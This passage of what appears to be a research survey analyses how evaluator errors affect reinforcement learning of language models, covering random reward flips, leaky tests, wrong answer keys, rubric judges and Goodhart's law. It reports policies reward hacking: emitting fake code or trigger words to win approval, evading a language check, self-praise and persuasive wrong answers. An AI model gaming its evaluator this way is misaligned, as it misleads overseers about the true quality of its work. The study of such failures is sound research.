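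Plesner and colleagues also raised the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B, with three to six runs per setting. Late in training, the average score was within one point of the clean run at flip rates up to 20%, two points lower at 30%, and much lower at 40% and above. Despite the paper's title, they warn that these results don't establish a safe flip rate. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference from the clean run goes from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

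They also trained Qwen3 8B on graduate-level science questions. Its best score rose from 0.540 to 0.600 with clean rewards and to 0.603 with 30% of the groups flipped. Each setting had one run, and the gain from clean rewards was too small for the errors to reduce it much.

### When slower learning means a lower score

If random errors only slow learning, more training should make up for them. Rad and colleagues estimate that with a J of 0.5, the policy needs about twice as many steps to follow the same path. But developers usually fix the number of steps in advance, so a run that learns at half speed stops halfway along the path. Rad and colleagues found differences between runs of equal length. The noisier runs might have caught up later, but the experiments were too short to test this.

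Extra training may not help when there is a drift penalty. With the penalty from earlier, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales. When errors are random, the expected reward replaces the true one, so the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one grow by a factor of e^(β × J) instead of e^β. Suppose the starting model is correct half the time and β is 3. With a perfect evaluator, the policy ends up correct about 95% of the time. With a J of 0.7 it reaches 89%, and with a J of 0.2 only 65%. The reward and the penalty balance at these points, so further training doesn't move the policy. With a J of 0.7, raising β to 4.3 would bring the policy back to 95%, but it would also weaken the penalty and allow more drift in every other respect.

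Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion for GRPO. Without a drift penalty, any positive J eventually leads to nearly perfect accuracy, while with one the policy settles at a level that depends on J. Gupta and Joshi summarize experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues that used a drift penalty and a fixed amount of training. Random flips of single answers reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. The training also lacked clipping, a common limit on how far one update can change the probability of an answer. Restoring clipping in a short test improved the noisy run by about 6 points, so the penalty and the fixed amount of training probably don't account for the whole loss.

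### Leaky tests

Real evaluators make nonrandom errors that the policy may still fail to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studied such errors on MBPP, the set of Python problems that Plesner and colleagues also used. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests accept 15.3% of the untrained model's programs that a longer set of tests rejects, though only about half of the accepted programs they inspected were wrong.

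Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the leaky tests than with stricter ones, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.20 points. The share of false positives didn't grow over 800 training steps. So the leaks inflated the reward without making the policy noticeably worse. The policy apparently found no general way to get wrong programs past many problems' tests, though a stronger model, or the same one trained for longer, might find one.

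Plesner and colleagues' "clean" runs probably contained some of these false positives too, because they treat the three supplied tests as the error-free standard. They acknowledge that passing a limited set of tests doesn't prove a program is correct.

### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys did more harm. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Zhu and Kang replaced entries in the answer key with a language model's wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the entries were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The trained models were also less likely than the untrained model to find at least one correct answer in several attempts.

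The J formula would be misleading here because it assumes the same error rates on every question. Suppose that, on the question whose correct answer is 46 but whose key lists 48, the policy answers 46 half the time, 48 a fifth of the time and other wrong numbers otherwise. The key accepts none of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so J is −0.4 and training on this question teaches the policy to answer 48. If 10% of questions are like this and the checker is perfect on the rest, the average J is 0.86, which looks good, but training still teaches wrong answers on the 10%. This may be why Cai and colleagues' correction for random errors failed on these keys, as Gupta and Joshi report, even when it was given the true error rates.

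Gupta and Joshi class these errors as ones the policy cannot trigger, but under the causal definition, the policy can induce the false positives. Each time the policy gives the wrong answer 48, training makes that answer more likely. This probably won't carry over to new questions unless the wrong entries in the answer key share a pattern. If many of them come from dropping a minus sign, for example, training could reinforce dropping minus signs on all questions.

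How much this happens depends on whose mistakes went into the key, because a policy will make its own habitual mistakes much more often than another model's. Accounts of the experiment differ on this point. Gupta and Joshi describe the entries as the trained model's own wrong answers, while Egashira and colleagues describe them as another language model's.

Egashira and colleagues also report that random answers in the answer key made training collapse entirely, whereas wrong answers written by a model only reduced the gains. This may seem surprising, since a policy can be rewarded for a plausible mistake but almost never for a random number. One possible explanation is that a plausible mistake often follows mostly sound reasoning, so rewarding it still teaches something useful, as Lv and colleagues argue about wrong answers in general. Another is that some of the model-written answers were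 in fact correct.

To test directly whether the policy influences these errors, one could take the questions with a wrong key and count how often the policy gives the key's wrong answer before and after training. If the count rises more than it does for a copy trained with the correct key, training has taught the policy to cause the errors.

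## Why do errors the policy can cause grow as training proceeds?

When errors are exogenous, Youden's J stays the same however the policy changes, so training keeps pushing in the same direction. Inducible error rates depend partly on the policy's responses, which training changes, so J can start positive and turn negative even though the evaluator stays the same.

### How a trait spreads

In the ideal case described earlier, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × reward) and rescales. Shapira and colleagues use this to work out what happens to any trait of the answers, such as agreeing with the user or containing a certain word. Let g be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, so that the average of g is the share of answers with the trait. Let Z be the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting policy's answers. Rescaling means dividing by Z, so the trained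 policy's average of g equals the starting policy's average of g × e^(β × reward), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g gives their theorem:

change in the trait's share = covariance of g and e^(β × reward) / Z

The covariance is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages, here taken over the starting policy's answers. It is positive if answers with the trait tend to have larger weights, and then the trait spreads. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the theorem becomes a comparison of two groups:

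change in the trait's share = p₁ × p₀ × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of starting answers with and without the trait, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(β × reward) in the two groups.

If β is small, the weight is roughly 1 + β × reward, so the trait spreads if answers with it have a higher average reward. If β is large, a few very high-scoring answers can dominate a group's average weight, and the effect can reverse. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every answer with the trait scores 1, while most answers without it score 0 and a few score more than 1. If one in ten of the answers without the trait scores 2, the average reward is 1 with the trait and 0.2 without it, and the trait spreads when β is small. But when β is above about 2.2, the trait ends up rarer than at the start.

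### A worked example

In an invented example, a policy gives correct answers 50% of the time, unpersuasive wrong answers 45% of the time and persuasive wrong answers 5% of the time. The evaluator approves 70% of the correct answers, 20% of the unpersuasive wrong ones and 90% of the persuasive wrong ones. At the start, the false positive rate is 27% and J is 0.43. The last column shows what would happen with a second evaluator, which also approves 70% of correct answers but approves 27% of wrong answers, persuasive or not.

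| β | Correct | Wrong, plain | Wrong, persuasive | False positive rate | Approved overall | Correct, with the second evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 27% | 49% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 33% | 7% | 33% | 55% | 61% |
| 5 | 74% | 5% | 20% | 75% | 71% | 90% |
| 10 | 57% | 0.3% | 42% | 89% | 78% | 99% |
| 20 | 15% | under 0.1% | 85% | 90% | 87% | over 99.9% |

At a β of 1, a developer could hardly tell the two evaluators apart. With the first evaluator, accuracy peaks at about 75% near a β of 4.4 and then falls, although the approval rate keeps rising. Accuracy rises at first because training removes the plain wrong answers, leaving mostly correct answers and persuasive wrong ones. The evaluator approves the persuasive wrong answers 20 percentage points more often than the correct ones, so the odds of a persuasive wrong answer relative to a correct one grow by a factor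 of e^(0.2 × β).

Shapira and colleagues prove that as β rises, a trait's share changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the trait and the reward under the *current* policy. If the trait is correctness and a share c of answers is correct, this covariance is c × (1 − c) × J. The second evaluator's J is always 0.43, so accuracy always rises. The first evaluator's J falls because a growing share of the wrong answers are persuasive, and accuracy peaks when J reaches zero.

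At a β of 10, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.97, roughly the same as for best-of-6 selection, so the optimization pressure in this example is not extreme.

### The same effect in best-of-N selection

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N selection, where the change in a trait's share is N times the covariance of g and U^(N−1). U rises with an answer's score, so selection favours traits that are common among the top-scoring answers.

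Suppose a reward model has learned the approval rates in the example exactly, so it scores correct answers 0.7, persuasive wrong answers 0.9 and other wrong answers 0.2. Best-of-N then picks a persuasive wrong answer whenever the N draws include one. With N = 4 this happens 19% of the time, and accuracy rises from 50% to 77%. With N = 16 it happens 56% of the time, and accuracy is 44%. With N = 64, accuracy is 4%.

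They also tested the predicted direction on real reward models, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they applied best-of-N to a separate model, agreement became more common as N grew on those questions and less common on the others. However, they used different instructions to produce the agreeing and correcting responses. They acknowledge that the scores may partly reflect an encouraging style, and did not control for length.

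### What happened when researchers built flaws into a checker

In these formulas, training reweights answers exactly, whereas real training adjusts a neural network using a few answers at a time. Egashira and colleagues studied real training in their addition experiments, which used sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four answers per problem. They tracked the true reward throughout with a perfect checker.

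Each run had one kind of checker error. The table shows how often the trained models solved 500 new problems on one attempt.

| Checker | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% | ideal |
| Approves a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
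| Approves answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

Egashira and colleagues use *delay* for runs whose true reward lags behind the ideal run but ends up at a similar level, though OLMo's 80.0% fits this definition only loosely. In a *plateau*, the true reward rises but stalls well below the ideal run, and in a *collapse* it eventually falls.

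Plateaus occur when the checker starts approving nearly everything. All four answers to a problem then get the same reward, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. In the "Certainly" run, Qwen probably lost consistency more than ability, since it still solved 90.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after training with a perfect checker.

The two trigger words had such different effects because they led the models to write different kinds of answers. With "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly, but with "python", they wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output.

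The pattern held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for 250 steps. The pattern was less stable for a model that had already had instruction training. When the checker approved near misses, that model collapsed at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers.

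### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker approved, so that it accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. This checker made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. A plausible reason is that the one-sided range trained the policy to err consistently in one direction.

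They found that two better predictors are how often the trigger appears in the starting policy's answers and the trigger's *conditional advantage*, which is the average push that a perfect checker would give to answers containing the trigger. The conditional advantage is positive if the trigger tends to appear in correct answers and negative if it tends to appear in wrong ones.

To test these predictors, they sampled 10,240 answers from the starting model and listed the three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of them. They then trained one model for each of about 60 phrases, with a checker that approved any answer containing the phrase. These four runs show the pattern:

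| Phrase the checker approves | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Rewarded phrases that occur with correct answers spread along with them, even if they are rare at first, and the true reward reaches a plateau. A common phrase that occurs with wrong answers makes the true reward collapse. For example, the model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions without solving anything. A rare phrase that occurs with wrong answers tends to disappear before it does any harm.

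Gupta and Joshi summarize this as damage that follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the starting frequency. The four runs don't quite fit that, because the product for "let me verify" lies between those for "reason step by" and "add the first", yet its run ended with a higher true reward than either.

The reweighting formula doesn't explain the collapses either. These checkers approve every correct answer and every answer with the trigger, so in the ideal case the ratio between correct answers and wrong ones with the trigger would never change. The formula probably falls short because it leaves out the habits a neural network learns, which carry over between problems. Writing fake code wins approval on every sum, while adding decimals accurately is harder and the policy has to do it afresh each time. Gupta and Joshi list the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO as the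 largest gap in the field.

### Why false negatives mostly shrink

The reweighting that makes false positives more common also makes false negatives rarer. If the evaluator wrongly rejects answers with some trait, those answers get low rewards, so the policy produces fewer of them.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, but 90% of the correct ones are in a format that the checker always rejects, and the checker is otherwise perfect. At a β of 5, the policy is correct 94% of the time, compared with 99% if the checker were perfect. The false negative rate has fallen from 90% to about 6%, because the policy has mostly switched to the accepted format.

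Egashira and colleagues saw this with the checker that rejected correct answers in English. At first it rejected almost all correct answers, but Qwen got around it by switching to Chinese, and OLMo by adding repetitive text that confused the language detector. The models learned more slowly than with the formatting rule, because they had to get around the language check before they could be rewarded for solving the sums.

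Even avoidable false negatives reduce performance when training time is limited. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with a rule-based checker's natural false negatives scored 51.82, compared with 54.46 when the researchers repaired them.

### What happens with language-model judges

Egashira and colleagues chose their checkers' flaws by hand. Language-model judges have unplanned flaws, which policies sometimes find. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 10 training runs on mathematics problems differed only in their random seed. Five collapsed, mostly because the policy had settled on an exploit within about 170 steps. In another study, 94% of the policy's outputs became a single phrase that the judge approved. In a third, a trained judge's rewards diverged from the true reward at around step 450.

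Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for less dramatic exploitation on medical and science questions. Each question came with a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that the judge marked as satisfied. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had three frontier models check the criteria that the judge had newly credited, and calculated the share that all three rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

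The rising share alone doesn't prove that the policy was inducing errors. As a policy satisfies the easy criteria, those left are the ones it can't satisfy, so a growing share of new credits would be mistakes even if the judge erred at random. The rewards are better evidence. If the error rates are constant, the expected evaluator reward can rise only when the true reward does. But with the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

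The judges made errors by crediting criteria that were only partly met, treating unstated content as stated, or accepting something merely related to what the criterion asked for. A language model sorted 53,447 of these errors by kind, and the proportions barely changed during training. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. So the policy seems to have made existing kinds of error more frequent without causing new ones.

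Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long a policy takes to find a known flaw. They trained Qwen3-4B with a judge that added 0.5 to its score when a response had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a layout or praise of the response itself. They tested four features on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight settings, the policy exploited the feature, starting between step 68 and step 478, and usually did worse on the task's own benchmark than a policy trained without the bonus. On the medical benchmark, for example, the self-praising policy scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for the policy trained without the bonus.

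Exploitation started earlier when the feature was more strongly associated with successful answers during the first 60 steps. Wang and colleagues measured this association by dividing the feature's odds of appearing in successful answers by its odds in unsuccessful ones. In the medical setting, exploitation started at steps 68, 91 and 460 for ratios of 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57. This pattern is based on only six cases, but it fits Egashira and colleagues' finding about conditional advantage.

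In *PROBE* (2026), the policy was an auditor model trained to get AI agents to break their operating rules, and a language-model judge decided whether they had. The judge had a flaw that nobody had introduced on purpose. On a sample that people also labelled, the judge reported violations in 77% of cases and the people in 20%. During training, the judge's reports that an agent had changed something without asking for confirmation rose from 133 to 302. A fixed program that checked the same rule confirmed none of them.

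### Adversarial without intent

Training samples responses and reinforces the ones the evaluator approves, so it is in effect a search for responses that win approval. If some wrong answers win approval more easily than correct ones, training will tend to find them, much as an attacker would by trying many inputs and keeping those that work. This can happen even if the policy has no information about the evaluator.

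Best-of-N shows this most clearly because it doesn't change the model, so all the pressure comes from selection. In the worked example, selecting from 64 answers yields a persuasive wrong answer 96% of the time, though each answer the policy produces still has only a 5% chance of being one. The next section discusses whether this counts as adversarial in the sense of Goodhart's law.

Unlike an attacker, training searches only among responses that the policy actually produces. Gupta and Joshi report that deliberate searches for inputs that fool judges pushed the false positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, but they treat this as an upper bound, and more realistic inputs had less effect. Training may therefore not find an attack that works on a judge. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers also doesn't show how well it will evaluate a policy trained on its verdicts.

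### What limits the growth

The factor p₁ × p₀ in the two-group formula is zero if the starting policy never shows the trait, so training has nothing to amplify. This is why the instruction-trained model that never wrote "python" did as well as it would have with a clean checker. In practice, a very rare trigger is almost as safe as an impossible one. Egashira and colleagues' main runs generated 128,000 answers each, so a trigger with a one-in-a-million chance per answer would have had only about a 12% chance of appearing at all, if its probability stayed the same. Shapira and colleagues point out that the factor is also close to zero when a policy is sure of the facts and almost never agrees with a user's mistake.

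A trigger also has to earn more reward than the alternatives. When the "python" rule worked only half the time, the policy hardly used it, because correct answers were always approved. When it worked 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps, ending at a lower level than the clean run.

Some triggers are hard for a policy to produce even when the judge rewards them. When Wang and colleagues directly asked their policy for each rewarded feature, it produced the required layout only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the others. Its use of the layout also grew unusually slowly during training.

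A drift penalty also limits this growth. In the worked example, a β of 5 holds the policy's share of persuasive wrong answers at 20%. Developers can also intervene directly, for instance by penalizing the trait or using a trusted checker on some steps, as a later section describes.

Other limits may only postpone the problem. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two features their policy never exploited were rare in those tasks, and that it might have found them with many more training steps.

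## Which forms of Goodhart's law describe each kind of error?

An evaluator's verdicts measure how good an answer is, and training turns that measure into a target. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked about monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure can fail in several ways, and an evaluator's random misclicks make it fail differently than a preference for confident answers does.

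### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) proposed four mechanisms for Goodhart's law, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave them simple models and subdivided some of them. Both texts distinguish a goal from a proxy. Here the goal is the true reward R* and the proxy is the evaluator reward.

The *regressional* form arises when the proxy equals the goal plus noise. A very high score partly reflects quality and partly luck, so the true reward is usually lower than the score suggests. In Garrabrant's basketball example, height helps, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties probably plays worse than the best player, who is only 6′3″. With evaluators, the noise could be misclicks. If a developer picks the top-rated of sixteen answers, that answer may be on top because the rater misclicked.

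In the *extremal* form, the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Height usually helps in basketball, but the tallest person on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces and would have struggled to play at all. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. People may have fitted a simple rule that was only roughly right in the range they had seen, or the relationship may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows. A judge model makes an extremal error if it grades ordinary essays well but approves an answer consisting of a single colon.

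In the *adversarial* form, someone with a different goal learns what the proxy is. For example, aspiring basketball players might lie about their height. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the proxy is the intended goal plus some other quantity X, and the agent promotes cases that have both a high X and whatever the agent wants. X and the agent's goal may be unrelated across all cases, but they are correlated among the cases that score well. An example with evaluators is a company that enters its chatbot in a public ranking and tunes it to charm voters.

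Manheim and Garrabrant also include *cobra effects*, in which the reward creates the agent's new aim. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the money.

The two texts define the *causal* form differently. For Garrabrant, it occurs when a measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Someone who wants to be taller might notice that tall people are good at basketball and start practising. Similarly, a developer might notice that good answers tend to be long and tell the model to write longer ones.

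Manheim and Garrabrant define the causal form as a failure in which the person using the proxy intervenes and thereby changes its relationship to the goal. This can happen without any misunderstanding. For example, a developer who knows that careful answers usually include citations may require citations in every answer. The answers may be no worse, but raters can no longer use citations to recognise a careful one. Manheim adds in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018) that misunderstanding the causal structure can also lead to regressional or extremal failures, and he counts a failure as causal only if the action itself changes that structure.

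### Random errors with a normal distribution

Suppose the true rewards of a policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the evaluator adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The scores then have a variance of 1.25. The covariance between score and true reward is 1, because an independent error adds nothing to it. When two variables are jointly normal, the expected value of one given the other lies on a straight line, whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the known variable. So

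expected true reward = mean + (score − mean score) × variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

The fraction is 0.8 here, so an answer that scores 2 has an expected true reward of 1.6. Gao and colleagues give this formula and show that it also holds approximately for any small, bounded error if the true rewards are normally distributed.

Best-of-16 selection with this evaluator picks an answer with an average score of 1.97 and an average true reward of 1.58. A perfect evaluator would pick one with an average true reward of 1.77. For best-of-1,000, the average score is 3.62 and the average true reward is 2.90, compared with 3.24 for a perfect evaluator. In both cases, the noise reduces the gain by about a tenth, but selecting from more answers still gives a better one on average. For this reason, Garrabrant calls the regressional form the most benign of the four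 and advises choosing the highest-scoring option anyway.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that this isn't Goodhart's law, since the measure was imperfect before anyone optimized it and doesn't get worse at the top. Whether that is right depends on what "worse" means. In the example, the correlation between score and true reward is 0.89 among all answers but 0.53 among the top-scoring 1%, so scores are less useful for telling the best answers apart, although answers with higher scores still have higher true reward on average.

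The regressional form fits exogenous errors best when a developer selects once, on a single verdict per answer. In reinforcement learning, most of the luck from these errors averages out. But a reward model trained on too few verdicts may treat some of the raters' misclicks as a pattern and give the same undeserved bonus whenever the pattern appears. The raters' exogenous errors then lead to inducible errors in the reward model.

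The regressional form can't fully explain why the true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In its formula, the expected true reward always rises with the score, but in the experiments it rose and then fell. The labels also contained no random errors, because the large reward model that stood in for the true reward always marked the answer it scored higher as better.

### When a few errors are enormous

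The formula above depends on very large errors being extremely rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, usually one of them is huge and the other is ordinary.

As an invented example, suppose the true rewards stay the same and the evaluator scores 99% of answers perfectly. On the other 1%, chosen at random, it adds an error that is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x².

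| Keep only answers scoring above | Share of answers kept | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.48 |
| 2 | 2.6% | 2.13 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.91 |
| 4 | 0.08% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.21 |

Almost no answer has a true reward near 10, so an answer that scores near 10 gets that score because of a huge error, not because of its quality. The strictest selection is therefore hardly better than picking at random, which gives an average true reward of 0. Garrabrant's advice to take the highest-scoring option fails here, even though the error is random and independent of the answer.

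Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If the error is independent of the true reward and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, the average true reward of the selected answers returns to the unselected average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward rises without limit.

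Kwa and colleagues also show that a drift penalty may not help. Suppose one answer in a million has an error of +1,000. If a policy gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 10, while its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08, compared with about 0.64 for best-of-4 selection. With heavy-tailed scores, some policies can have an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, and their true reward need not improve. They point out that training won't necessarily find these policies.

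They looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. One of them gave roughly normal scores to 16,000 responses from a chat model, but a test of the same reward model on random token sequences was ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for inputs with very high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.03 points on average, at a KL divergence of about 13. So this problem seems unlikely in the models they tested, but they warn that future reward models may differ. It can't arise when the evaluator only approves or rejects, because a bounded reward can't have heavy tails.

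*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines how the correlation between proxy and goal behaves among the top-scoring options. It calls Goodhart's law weak if further selection becomes useless and strong if it becomes harmful. For a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, the goal levels off as selection increases if the error is exponentially distributed. If the error follows a power law, like the one in the table, the goal rises and then falls back to its unselected average.

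Their rough rule for errors with thick tails is that, if the overall correlation is 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% may already be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, the correlation falls extremely slowly as selection gets stricter.

Selection can do more harm if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail when the goal is low. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal falls towards minus infinity. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives another example, in which the goal can't fall below zero and large errors mostly occur when the goal is small. Selection then drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter.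 These constructed examples prove that such harm is possible but don't show how common it is.

These errors can still be exogenous. An evaluator could make more extreme mistakes on bad answers while still treating equally bad answers the same way. So exogenous errors are safe only under further conditions, just as randomly flipped approvals are safe only while Youden's J is positive.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also work out the normal case in which the error and the goal have a covariance c. The slope in the earlier formula becomes

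(variance of true reward + c) / (variance of true reward + variance of error + 2c)

With the earlier variances of 1 and 0.25, the slope is 0.73 if c is 0.2 and 0.94 if c is −0.2. In both cases the true reward varies more than the error, which keeps the slope positive. If the error varies more, the slope can be negative. For example, if the true reward has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and c is −1.5, the slope is −0.25, and selecting for high scores makes the answers worse. This evaluator's errors are larger than the real differences in quality and mostly favour bad answers.

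The two papers define their labels differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum, so the 2024 paper's power-law case is only weak under their definition. They call an effect "benign" if the correlation vanishes among the top scores while the goal keeps rising, as with normally distributed variables.

### A tone that accompanies quality

Inducible errors need separate treatment because the policy can change the features they depend on. The rater described earlier makes this kind of error by approving every confident answer without checking it.

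If the developer only selects among the starting model's answers, confidence remains a useful sign of correctness. Of the confident answers, 80% are correct, so best-of-N raises accuracy from 50% towards 80%, but no further. Exact reweighting of the model's answers, as in the ideal formula for training, has the same limit. But a neural network can learn to sound confident in every answer. The rater then approves everything, and accuracy returns to 50% if nothing else has changed.

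This is Garrabrant's causal form. He suggests recognising it by checking whether it disappears when people only choose among existing cases instead of acting to raise the proxy. The rater's flaw therefore takes the regressional form when people select among existing outputs, and the causal form once training changes how the model writes.

Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no more informative. They treat the causal form as a generalisation of the regressional form and expected the two to behave alike in their experiments. That expectation is reasonable for best-of-N, but it may understate the problem for a policy that learns to produce the feature on its own.

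Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme is harder to apply because the classification depends on who intervenes. When a teacher changes the grades, they count it as a causal case if the teacher is the one using the measure, but as a different case if the teacher is an agent under someone else's rules. A policy that adopts a confident tone closely resembles their cobra effect, in which an agent raises the proxy through a cause that had been constant or unnoticed. They describe the cobra effect as a causal failure produced by an agent and classify it as adversarial.

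### Answers unlike any the evaluator has seen

Other inducible errors appear only when training moves the policy toward answers unlike those the evaluator was trained on. Suppose the true value of an answer x hundred words long is x − x²/10, which peaks at 500 words and falls to zero at 1,000. If a reward model was trained only on answers of up to 200 words, the straight line 0.8x fits them to within 0.1, but it predicts a value of 8 for an answer of 1,000 words. The line fits the training data well, and the error arises because optimization pushes answers beyond the lengths where the line is accurate.

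Gao and colleagues think this extremal form was mainly responsible for the falling true reward in their experiments. For reinforcement learning, the true reward fitted the curve

true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants for a given set-up. They suggest that b mostly reflects the extremal form. It shrank as they made the reward model larger. On some simplifying assumptions, refitting the reward model k times with fresh labels adds b × d × log k, which would offset the extremal part but leave the regressional part alone.

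The flawed addition checkers described earlier mostly fit here too. The checker that approved any answer containing "python" made few mistakes at first, because the word was rare, but was nearly always wrong after training. One could also call this causal Goodhart, since writing "python" doesn't make a sum correct.

Optimizing a fixed proxy can lower the true reward even without an opponent. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran simulations in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent crosses, with a fixed reward that differed from the true one. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. They explain this geometrically. The possible policies form a many-sided solid, and optimization climbs towards the corner with the highest proxy reward. The climb improves both rewards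 while they point in similar directions, but near the end the path may turn along an edge towards a corner with a lower true reward.

### Does the adversarial form need an adversary?

Garrabrant defines adversarial Goodhart by an agent with a different goal, and in Manheim and Garrabrant's main case the agent acts knowing how the proxy will be used. A policy whose wrong answers persuade evaluators resembles this form, because they come to score well through their effect on the evaluator. But a language model in training might have no such goal. As the example of persuasive wrong answers showed, selection alone can favour answers that mislead.

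In 2022, Gao and colleagues used the narrower definition of the adversarial form, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They didn't expect to see this because their models were not powerful enough to do it, and they warned that their curves might no longer hold for models that were.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines the adversarial form more broadly, as any case where an optimizer exploits the gap between proxy and goal. Its example is a model that RLHF has made agreeable, so that it goes along with ambiguous requests. In that case, the training signal itself is the adversary. Among the exploits of coding agents, however, it classes as adversarial only those where the agent reads the checking program to extract the expected outputs. It classes hollow implementations and faked outputs as extremal, and answers that satisfy the letter of an instruction as causal.

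Under the broader definition, the adversarial form could include the causal and extremal ones, because every inducible error that training amplifies involves an optimizer and a gap. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* raised a similar objection to the original category, arguing that it was too broad and that it refers to agents while at least the regressional and extremal forms are statistical. It ultimately accepted the category but suggested subdividing it, for example by separating cases in which the agent corrupts the information that people use to judge it. Manheim replied that failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

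In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz removes the adversarial category and classifies every failure as a mistake about what causes what (structure), the form of a relationship (function) or how chance varies (randomness). Optimization against the person relying on the measure is only one reason a correct model may go out of date. In these terms, the rater who trusts confidence is wrong about structure, the straight line for answer length is wrong about function, and someone who expects normal errors when they are heavy-tailed is wrong about randomness.

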